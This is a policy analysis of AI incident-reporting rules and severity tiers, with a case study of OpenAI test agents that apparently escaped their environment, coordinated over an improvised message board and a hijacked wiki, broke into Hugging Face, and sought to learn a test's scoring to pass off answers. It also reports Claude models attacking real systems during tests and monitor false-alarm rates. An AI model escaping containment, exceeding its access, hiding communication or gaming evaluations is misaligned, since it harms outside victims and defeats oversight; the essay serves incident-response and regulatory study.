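That same week, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits set by its operator. The definition does not require harm, so many control incidents would count only as hazards under the OECD's definition. A "near-miss" is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, so it may be two steps away from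 any harm.

The definition also leaves out some dangerous events. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies don't treat this as primarily a control incident, because the attacker instructed the agent.

The practices call for each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, decide in advance how it will respond to defined scenarios, and run drills. This is close to tiered activation inside a company. The agencies accept that some practices may depend on an incident's severity, but they list severity scores as future work. Until a common scale exists, one company's level 3 may be another's level 5, and the government can't set a trigger that means the same thing to both. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as areas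 for future work.

*Congress moves at tech pace* describes a more graded proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in July 2026. The bill would require reports within 72 hours. Three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, but the government could intervene only in large events. This is a sensible way to combine broad reporting with rare intervention.

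### Waiting for confirmed harm

Early in an incident, investigators may not know whether anyone has suffered harm, or whether the AI system caused it. Article 73 requires a provider to report once a causal link is reasonably likely, and to report a death as soon as it suspects such a link. But if it is unclear whether the harm has happened at all, the provider usually has no duty to report.

SB 53 has the same problem with stolen weights. A developer has no duty under the law to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the authorities have lost their best chance to contain it. Under Gomez and colleagues' criteria for an international response, the same theft would qualify for immediate escalation if nobody had confirmed containment.

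Harm can also build up from many acts that look innocent on their own. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* gives the example of state-linked hackers who broke a cyberattack into small tasks for Claude. Because the damage came from the combination of tasks rather than a single event, it is unclear whether the attack would have been reportable under the draft guidance on Article 73.

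Triggers based on confirmed harm are easy to apply because a company can tell whether someone has died. Almost any fault "could have" caused harm in the right circumstances, and it seems unfair to penalise a company for failing to report a possibility. But legislators could make a pre-harm trigger just as definite by listing specific events, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent leaving its test environment, as WHO does with its four diseases. A company could tell whether one of these events had occurred without estimating the harm that might have followed.

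The AI Act also has a gap before release. It doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a product reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it's unclear how this exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

### Deadlines, investigations and powers

The steps that follow a report under Article 73 are the same whether the incident hurt one person or a thousand. The provider investigates its own incident, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately.

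EU authorities also have strong powers, but these depend mainly on whether a system is dangerous or a company has broken the law. In the text that Osborne Clarke reprints, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the breach extends beyond its own country, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. Breadth therefore adds layers of oversight here, much as it did in tier 3 of the dosing example.

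For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can demand records, inspect premises and appoint outside experts. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company refuses to cooperate. It can open a formal investigation if it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. These powers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, in which regulators escalate in response to a company's conduct rather than the harm.

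The Commission still seems to be near the base of that pyramid. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed in response. Several advocacy groups and researchers want the Commission to evaluate the models next, and then to impose fines and remove models from the market. According to *Trust but Verify*, California has to decide how to sort incident reports, among other things, as it puts SB 53 into effect.

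Current rules mostly scale the reporting deadline, which may be the least useful thing to scale. Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and notified the police in early October. A 15-day limit starting at detection would probably have made no difference, because almost all of the delay came before detection. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to two saves at most 13 days, while better monitoring could have saved about two months.

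### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which the AI policy research organisation published on 18 September 2026, proposes changes to both the EU and the US state rules:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
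4. Require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to their source.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would close most of the gaps around confirmed harm and testing. GovAI's main example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold. The third would make the depth of an investigation depend on the incident's severity. The EU rules don't do this, since they don't require an independent outside investigation of any incident.

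The other changes depend on tracing agents and preserving data. If a company finds that an unknown agent has broken into its systems, it can't warn the developer until it knows whose agent it was. If the developer deletes the logs before an independent investigator arrives, the investigator has to rely on what the developer remembers.

### The case against wider reporting

Every new reporting duty takes time that engineers could spend fixing the fault, and many companies already have other reports to file. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification and a month after that for a final report. Suppose hackers attack such a product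 that is also a high-risk AI system, steal customers' data and cause a serious injury. Its maker may owe reports to the cybersecurity authorities, the data protection authority and the AI regulator while trying to stop the attack.

Duplicate reporting is a real problem, but lawmakers can fix it without giving up the information. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a platform that sends a manufacturer's single report to all the relevant cybersecurity authorities. The EU could extend this platform to AI incidents. Article 73 already removes some duplication. Makers of AI medical devices, and certain providers with equivalent duties under other EU laws, only have to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73.

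The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) acknowledges in its preamble that the compliance burden of the EU's AI rules is heavier than expected. It attributes this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. This is weak evidence against incident reporting, which had not yet started for high-risk systems.

Too many reports could also overwhelm regulators. The imaginary regulator handles 1,000 incidents a year with about four investigators. If near misses were 30 times as common as incidents and all were reported, it would receive 30,000 more reports a year. Spending four hours on each, as for a minor incident, would take 120,000 hours, or about 75 more people. A ten-minute check of each would take 5,000 hours, or about three more people. That would still nearly double the staff, and ten minutes may not be enough to recognize an important report.

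Grouping reports would help, because many will describe the same fault. In Boston and colleagues' auditing experiment, a single defect produced nearly all the findings. Regulators could also make only some reports mandatory. CSET proposes requiring companies to report a defined set of incidents, letting them volunteer others, and giving the public an easy way to report what they see. The public channel could matter most, because internal monitoring uncovered few of the incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied.

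A workable compromise would be to require full reports of serious harm and of a short list of dangerous events, and to accept brief voluntary reports of everything else. However, companies would probably report harmless near misses more readily than embarrassing ones.

### Developers who classify their own incidents

Under all of these rules, the company usually makes the first decision about whether an event qualifies. Nuclear plant operators also classify their own emergencies, but they use NRC-approved readings that inspectors can check afterwards. AI developers often have to interpret vague terms. Even for general-purpose models in the EU, the criteria for a serious incident are still partly unspecified, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* notes.

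Developers also have a reason to interpret these terms narrowly. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable without common standards. Some developers may not know about an incident, because a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't see what happens on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain.

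A safe harbour tries to change the incentive. The proposal in IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* would protect companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and would punish them for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The two measures work better together, as some invented figures show. Suppose a report would cost a company $5 million in lawsuits, and there is a 10% chance that someone will discover the incident if the company hides it. If discovered, the company pays the same $5 million plus a penalty, *P*. A company that cares only about money reports when

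0.1 × (5 + *P*) > 5

so the penalty has to exceed $45 million. If a safe harbour cuts the cost of reporting to $1 million, a penalty of just over $5 million is enough. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would be too low in either case. But if the chance of discovery rose to 20%, a company with the safe harbour would expect to lose $1.2 million by hiding the incident, and even California's maximum penalty would be enough.

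A safe harbour may protect too much. If it shields a company from claims by the people it harmed, it lowers *s*, the share of the harm that the company bears, and so weakens the company's incentive to repair the fault. A narrower version would stop plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but let them sue using other evidence. American aviation offers similarly limited protection. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty, but not if the event was an accident or a crime. The EU offers less protection than either version. According to act legal, the Commission's position is only that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

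Independent investigation addresses self-classification more directly. CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, has called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate, because voluntary reports have proved insufficient. The federal practices encourage developers to work with outside auditors, but an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient.

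An independent agency would still need its own way of learning about incidents. If it could act only when a developer rated an incident as severe, the developer could avoid an investigation by choosing a lower rating. The agency would need the power to open a case after a complaint, a news story or a warning from another company, and to change the developer's rating once it has seen the logs.

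## Why is an incident's size hard to judge when it begins?

Even a developer that wants to rate an incident honestly can get it badly wrong at the start, because the people who can see what the AI system is doing often don't know whom it is hurting. The victims may also be unable to help, since they often don't know where the harm is coming from. The break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, because both companies published dated accounts of it.

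### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to August 2026

OpenAI was training and testing several models as agents, including a research model that it never meant to release. One test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model finds and exploits security flaws. To see what the models could do at their best, OpenAI ran the test without some of the usual safeguards, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. The agents left that environment and attacked Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

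| Date | Who knew what | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One OpenAI team had seen an agent use a message board that agents had improvised inside a shared internal service. The team had also seen unapproved internet access. | Testing continued |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff had traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board and moving through the internal network. | They advised that the test didn't need to stop |
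| 5 July | Responders had found that agents had taken control of the shared service. The leaders in charge did not know about the message board. | OpenAI took the service offline, closed the known security hole and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's staff had detected an intruder. Nobody at OpenAI knew of the attack. | Hugging Face contained the attack |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's staff knew that AI agents had broken in, but not whose agents they were. | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
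| 19 July | OpenAI's responders had an alert about unusual activity in their own systems and no reason to connect it with Hugging Face. | They began to stop ExploitGym five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20–21 July | The two companies found that credentials in files left by OpenAI's agents matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. | OpenAI began wider containment on 20 July and told the public on 21 July |

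Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. By then the agents had run their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still working out whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data. It had also told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

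The known size of the incident kept growing after the attack was over. In its first announcement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. On 26 August, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a review OpenAI had requested. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents were previously believed to be responsible.

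The explanation changed as well. In July, OpenAI thought the agents had broken into Hugging Face to find the test answers. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could pass the answers off as honest work.

### What could a responder have concluded on 27 June?

Anyone who knows what happened in July will find it hard to judge the on-call staff fairly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review case histories that came in two versions, with the same care but either a temporary or a permanent injury. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

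A fair judgement of 27 June therefore has to ignore the attack two weeks later. It also has to ignore the agents' takeover of the shared service on 26 June, because responders didn't discover it until 5 July.

There were decent reasons to let the test run. Nobody had reported any harm. ExploitGym tests models on attacking software, so security tools were likely to pick up activity that looked like an attack. OpenAI also trains its models to exchange messages and divide up work on some tasks.

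But the staff knew that the agents were communicating through a service that OpenAI had provided for another purpose, and were using it to move through the network. The staff could have concluded from this that a barrier had failed and that nobody knew how far the agents had got, even though they couldn't have predicted an attack on Hugging Face.

The alert would have been much more alarming to a responder who knew what the other team had seen in late May. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents have reached the internet in 100 of every 10,000 tests that set off such an alert. Another team has reported unapproved internet access in 80 of those 100 tests, and has mistakenly reported it in 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. A responder who knows only about the alert would put the chance that agents have reached the internet at 1%, while one who also knows about the report would put it at 80 out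 of 575, or about 14%.

OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the on-call staff knew what the other team had seen. The leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues had come across it by then. Failing to pass this information on is easier to criticise than letting the test run, because the information would have been worth sharing even if the alert had turned out to be harmless.

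A firmer judgment would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms, which OpenAI's technical report does not state. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so the account of 27 June is OpenAI's own. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it wrote "should have".

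The decision to resume testing after 5 July is harder to defend. By then, responders knew that agents had taken control of an important internal service. They took the service offline the same day, withdrew the agents' credentials and reported the security flaw to the software's maker. This was a reasonable response to the harm so far, an outage of one service inside OpenAI. But the flaw was only part of the cause. The agents had also kept looking for ways around their restrictions. OpenAI resumed the tests without addressing this, and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. If oversight only had to match the harm already done, OpenAI's response would have looked about right.

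OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make its monitors better at spotting the same kinds of behaviour.

### How did governments class the attack?

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

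Other parts of government took the attack more seriously. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena in August, and other states asked OpenAI to preserve its documents (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). By mid-November, Bonta had sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

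California thus treated the same event as too small to report and serious enough for a lawsuit. These positions are compatible because the reporting law depends mainly on how much harm occurred, while the lawsuit is about how OpenAI behaved. But the state's power to demand records came into use about ten weeks after OpenAI told the public. A reporting duty is supposed to give officials the facts much sooner.

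OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that other lawyers doubt the Act covers the attack. The duty to report begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the damage. One of its commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which strengthens the case that the Act applied. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that in October the EU was investigating the attack.

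Two other OpenAI incidents show that a formal report can be a poor guide to an incident's size. In one, agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that this caused measurable harm, yet OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. In the other, the AI Office knew of a security incident but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

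### Seeing the hazard or seeing the harm

For a week after the attack, the evidence of the hazard and the evidence of the harm were held by different companies. OpenAI's logs recorded agents that had got around their restrictions, but its staff didn't know that the agents had broken into another company. Hugging Face's staff could examine the damage, but they couldn't tell who ran the agents or whether the agents were still active.

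Each company would have rated the incident too low on its own evidence. OpenAI saw what looked like a security problem in one internal service, which staff had already repaired, and Hugging Face saw what looked like an intrusion that was over. But the agents were still running. Between 13 and 19 July, they turned back to OpenAI's own systems and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. The two companies were in contact on 17 July but did not realise they were dealing with the same incident until three days later, when they compared lists of stolen credentials.

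Most AI services involve several companies, so an incident's size will often be hard to judge when it begins. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and the developers of other applications, and that none of them can see every sign of harm. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, expect the problem to grow as companies' agents begin to deal with one another. Some failures will then arise between agents from different organisations, and no single organisation's controls will cover them.

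Automated monitoring detects only some incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Yan and colleagues found that people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents they studied in Microsoft's generative AI cloud services. Internal monitoring had detected only 5% of the public incidents that Mumtaz and colleagues studied. Differences between the two samples probably explain much of the gap. Many of Microsoft's incidents came from infrastructure faults, and software can easily detect a server that stops responding. But a false statement that causes a stranger to lose a job may leave no trace in the developer's systems, because the service worked normally throughout.

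The German wiki is a more extreme case. Outside researchers discovered it, and neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had noticed anything.

Anthropic also learned of some incidents long after they happened. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four cases, found only in later reviews, in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and it found no attempt to hide their actions.

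Concealment therefore can't explain why nobody noticed sooner. Staff who believed a test was sealed off had little reason to search its logs for outside victims. Attacks on a simulated company and a real one may also have looked much the same from inside the test. The harm had already occurred by the time of the reviews, so the first possible rating came too late to affect the immediate response. The same was true of the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

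### One fault in many places

The number of agents in the Hugging Face attack was hard to estimate because copies of the same models were running in many separate tests. Someone who read the log of one test would have seen only one agent misbehaving. Investigators had to compare logs from different tests and trace the messages between agents to discover that 700 had joined the attack.

Ordinary products have the same problem without any communication between agents. In the invented dosing example, suppose each of the 300 clinics has a 1-in-500 chance of noticing the error and telling the developer on the first day. The chance that the developer hears nothing that day is

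(1 − 1/500)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

so silence is slightly more likely than not, even though the fault is present everywhere. The developer can do better by checking where the faulty version is running, but only if it knows that the version is to blame. A complaint about one wrong dose could equally come from a typing error by a nurse.

Copies also make it hard to know when an incident is over. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved. But on 25 July it stopped the training and use of models derived from the main one, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. Nothing suggests that this last version did any harm.

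The same weakness can also exist at several developers. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed, in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, that their models had hacked real systems during tests. Each case alone might have seemed like one company's mistake. Together, they suggest that developers had been relying on test environments that their newest models could escape or that people had set up badly. No one could have seen that pattern from a single company's incident report.

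### When agents move faster than responders

On 11 July, an agent ran its first command on one of Hugging Face's servers. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. An investigator who had rated the intrusion correctly at the start would have had to raise the rating by then.

The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 agents had obtained credentials that let them read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37. Five and a half hours is quick compared with the deadlines of days in the reporting laws, but the incident became much more severe in that time.

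Investigation normally makes a rating more accurate, but when an incident is growing quickly, the facts responders collect soon go out of date. Responders might spend three hours establishing exactly what agents could reach at noon and finish with a less accurate picture of the present than they had when they started.

People can shorten some of the delay. OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI, which helps to explain how it could contain the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. But even with faster analysis, OpenAI's on-call staff wouldn't have known what their colleagues had seen in May unless someone recognised that the two groups' observations were related.

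### Fukushima and Ebola

Fast-moving software isn't the only reason for low first ratings. Regulators rate nuclear accidents on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7, and each level stands for roughly ten times the severity of the level below. An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. The official rating then rose in steps:

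| Date in 2011 | Provisional rating |
|---|---|
| 12 March | 4, for one reactor |
| 18 March | 5, for each of three reactors |
| 12 April | 7, for the three reactors together |

On this scale, the final rating represents an accident about a thousand times as severe as the first rating did. Most of the rise came from new estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March. The regulator also switched from rating each reactor separately to rating a single event, but adding three similar accidents together only roughly triples the total, while the step from 5 to 7 represents a hundredfold increase.

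The 2011 tsunami cut the power to many of the instruments at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, so some uncertainty about the accident's size was unavoidable. The plant's owner, TEPCO, added to it by waiting until May to declare a meltdown. In 2016, TEPCO acknowledged that under its own manual it could have done so by 14 March 2011.

The low rating did less damage than it might have, because the evacuation didn't depend on it. The government told people within 3 kilometres to leave on the first evening, and had widened the zone to 20 kilometres by the next night, when the rating was still 4. Officials use the scale to tell the public how serious an event is. If they had also reserved large evacuations for level 5 and above, people near the plant would have waited another six days.

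During the West African Ebola outbreak, officials knew much more about the harm but were slow to raise the level of response. The first patient probably fell ill in Guinea in December 2013. On 23 March 2014, WHO published Guinea's notification of 49 cases and 29 deaths. About a week later, Liberia confirmed its first cases, which showed that the outbreak had crossed a border. WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, 138 days after publishing the notification. By then, countries had reported about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths. The outbreak eventually killed more than 11,000 people.

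Part of the reason was that reports of new cases fell during April and May while the disease kept spreading. Some families were hiding sick relatives, and the disease was reaching places that health workers weren't watching. Many officials took the drop in reports to mean that the outbreak was ending, much as people could take a lack of reports from 300 clinics to mean that nothing was wrong.

The other reason was that WHO officials feared the consequences of moving to the higher tier. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that they discussed an emergency declaration in early June 2014 and worried that it would anger the affected countries and hurt their economies. Better surveillance would not have solved that problem, because the officials already had enough facts to act on. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, lacked important facts on 27 June.

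Fukushima and Ebola are well known partly because the early response was too weak, so they can't show how often first ratings are too low. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, by contrast, early figures from Mexico made the virus look far deadlier than it was, because hospitals counted gravely ill patients while most people with mild infections never saw a doctor. The United States reported its first two cases to WHO on 18 April, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. Critics later accused WHO of overreacting. Investigators could overestimate the danger of a new AI product in the same way if they first hear of it through lawsuits over a few terrible cases and don't know how many people used it without harm.

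## How should a tier be chosen before the facts are known?

Doctors often have to act before they are sure what is wrong. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, they may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria isn't very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy, which is highly toxic. People choosing a tier for an AI incident can likewise decide how sure they need to be by considering how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

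### The probability threshold

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer turned this reasoning into a formula in 1975. Suppose that activating a tier wastes *C* if the incident turns out to be small and averts a loss of *L* if it turns out to be large. If *p* is the probability that the incident is large, activation is worthwhile when the expected saving exceeds the expected waste:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

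which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give an equivalent rule based on a treatment's benefit and harm. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the idea to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is much like moving an incident to a higher tier.

In this formula, *L* is what the response saves minus its cost. Some people instead use *L* for the whole loss and assume that the response costs *C* whether or not the incident is large. The threshold is then *C* / *L*. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this version to decide when someone should review an AI system's answer. If *C* is 20 and *L* is 50, the first version gives a threshold of 29% and the second gives 40%, so two regulators with the same figures could disagree only because they define *L*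 differently.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 alerts, of which 5 concern grave incidents. A detector catches 90% of the grave ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Grave | Not grave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 49.75 | 54.25 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 945.25 | 945.75 |

Of the 54.25 flagged alerts, 4.5 are grave, or about 8%. The detector classifies most alerts correctly, but minor alerts are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags far outnumber the grave ones.

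Many people, including doctors, find this hard to believe. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Doctors asked for this figure often give 80% instead.

Detectors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested one that scored well on a standard measure of separating attacks from other activity. When 2% of cases were attacks, it still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The result also depended on which cases without a successful attack were included, because the detector wrongly flagged about 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of those that were hard to tell from attacks.

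*StepShield* (2026) reports a much better result, with about 60% of a detector's alerts being true. The detector caught 95.4% of the agents that had gone rogue and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others, so it performed about as well as the invented detector above. More of its alerts were true because rogue agents were more common in that test, at 8.1%. If it screened the regulator's 1,000 alerts, of which only 0.5% are grave, about 8% of those it flagged would be grave.

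### Different thresholds for different steps

An 8% chance of a grave incident may be enough for one response and far too little for another. In this example, every step averts a loss of 50 if the incident is grave:

| Step | Cost if needless | Threshold | Worthwhile for any alert (0.5%)? | Worthwhile for a flagged alert (8%)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs | 0.1 | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Open an inquiry | 1 | 2% | No | Yes |
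| Pause one function | 4 | 7.4% | No | Barely |
| Shut the system down | 20 | 29% | No | No |

If the regulator opened an inquiry into each of the 54 flagged alerts, it would avert losses of 225 and waste about 50. If it shut down all 54 systems instead, it would avert the same losses but waste 995.

An inquiry can also provide the evidence for a stronger step. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), experienced security analysts recognise about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. If the regulator's investigators did equally well, and their mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, an alert they confirmed would have a 20–29% chance of being grave, up from 8% before the inquiry. Even at the top of that range, a shutdown would only just be worthwhile. The regulator would usually need more evidence, such as a confirmed victim, and could pause the faulty function while gathering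 it.

The table overstates the value of inquiries, because harm continues while investigators work. Suppose an inquiry averts only 30 of the 50. Compared with an inquiry, a shutdown would avert 20 more if the incident were grave and waste 19 more if it weren't. The shutdown would then be the better choice only if the probability that the incident was grave exceeded 19 / (19 + 20), or 49%. If the harm spread so fast that an inquiry averted only 5, that threshold would fall to about 30%. A less disruptive alternative therefore makes a drastic step harder to justify, unless the incident is moving quickly.

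### When nobody knows the numbers

Responders often lack a good estimate of *p*. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions with its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 led to alerts of moderate severity, and none to an alert at the highest level. The gravest misbehaviour could be extremely rare, or the monitor could be missing it. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI can't yet confidently measure how often its monitor misses problems in real use.

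The losses are uncertain too. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) warns that its threshold for acting on a damaged bridge depends on the assumed costs of rebuilding, deaths and traffic delays, so engineers elsewhere shouldn't simply copy it. An average loss can also obscure a rare disaster. *Algorithmic Insurance* (2021) compares thresholds based on average costs with those based on costs in the worst scenarios. If *L* averages 50 but reaches 300 in the worst tenth of cases, the shutdown threshold is 29% using the average loss and about 6% using the loss in the worst tenth. The average already includes those worst cases, so a regulator that uses the lower threshold chooses to be especially cautious about disasters.

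People may also disagree about whose losses count. If the company that runs the system bears a fifth of the harm, its own *L* is 10 instead of 50, and its threshold for a shutdown is 20 / 30, or 67%. A company that cares only about money could therefore report the probability honestly and still leave the system running when the public would want it off. This is a good reason for regulators to set the threshold, even when the company acts on it.

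Responders can use the formula without a precise estimate of *L* by calculating how large it would have to be to change their decision. At a probability of 8.3%, an inquiry that costs 1 is worthwhile if *L* is more than about 11, while a shutdown that costs 20 needs an *L* of more than about 220. If everyone agrees that the loss is between 20 and 100, they should open the inquiry and leave the system running.

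The formula can also mislead people who are sure about the fault but don't know how far it will spread. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a similar problem with patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. If doctors define the disease as the second clot, they count the same harm in both the probability and the loss. They should take the risk of another clot as given and compare the harm that treatment would prevent with the harm it would cause. For a confirmed AI fault, a tier that imposes a burden of 20 and prevents half of the remaining harm is worthwhile if the expected harm is above 40.

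Another mistake is to treat 50% as the point of greatest doubt. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) assume that missing a cyberattack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9%. As a precaution, they also want analysts to escalate highly uncertain alerts that fall just below the threshold. But they define high uncertainty as a probability between 45% and 55%, so every such alert is already far above 9% and the precaution has no effect. An estimate of 8% deserves a second look much more than one of 50%, because a small error could change the decision.

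### What waiting costs

Harm that doubles every 6 hours is 16 times as large after 24 hours and 4,096 times as large after 72 hours. Growth slows once a fault has reached most of the people it can reach, but by then it is too late for a higher tier to protect them.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if the new information could change the decision and will arrive soon enough. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an incident is grave, and a test would settle the question. Without the test, the regulator should order the shutdown, because 40% is above the 29% threshold. If it waits for the test, it avoids wasting 20 on a minor incident, but an additional harm, *D*, builds up in the meantime if the incident is grave. Waiting is better when

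*p* × *D* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

Here, *D*, the harm added while waiting, has to be less than 30. If the harm so far is 1 and doubles every 6 hours, it will grow by 15 in 24 hours and by 31 in 30 hours. The regulator should therefore wait for a test that takes 24 hours, but not for one that takes 30 hours.

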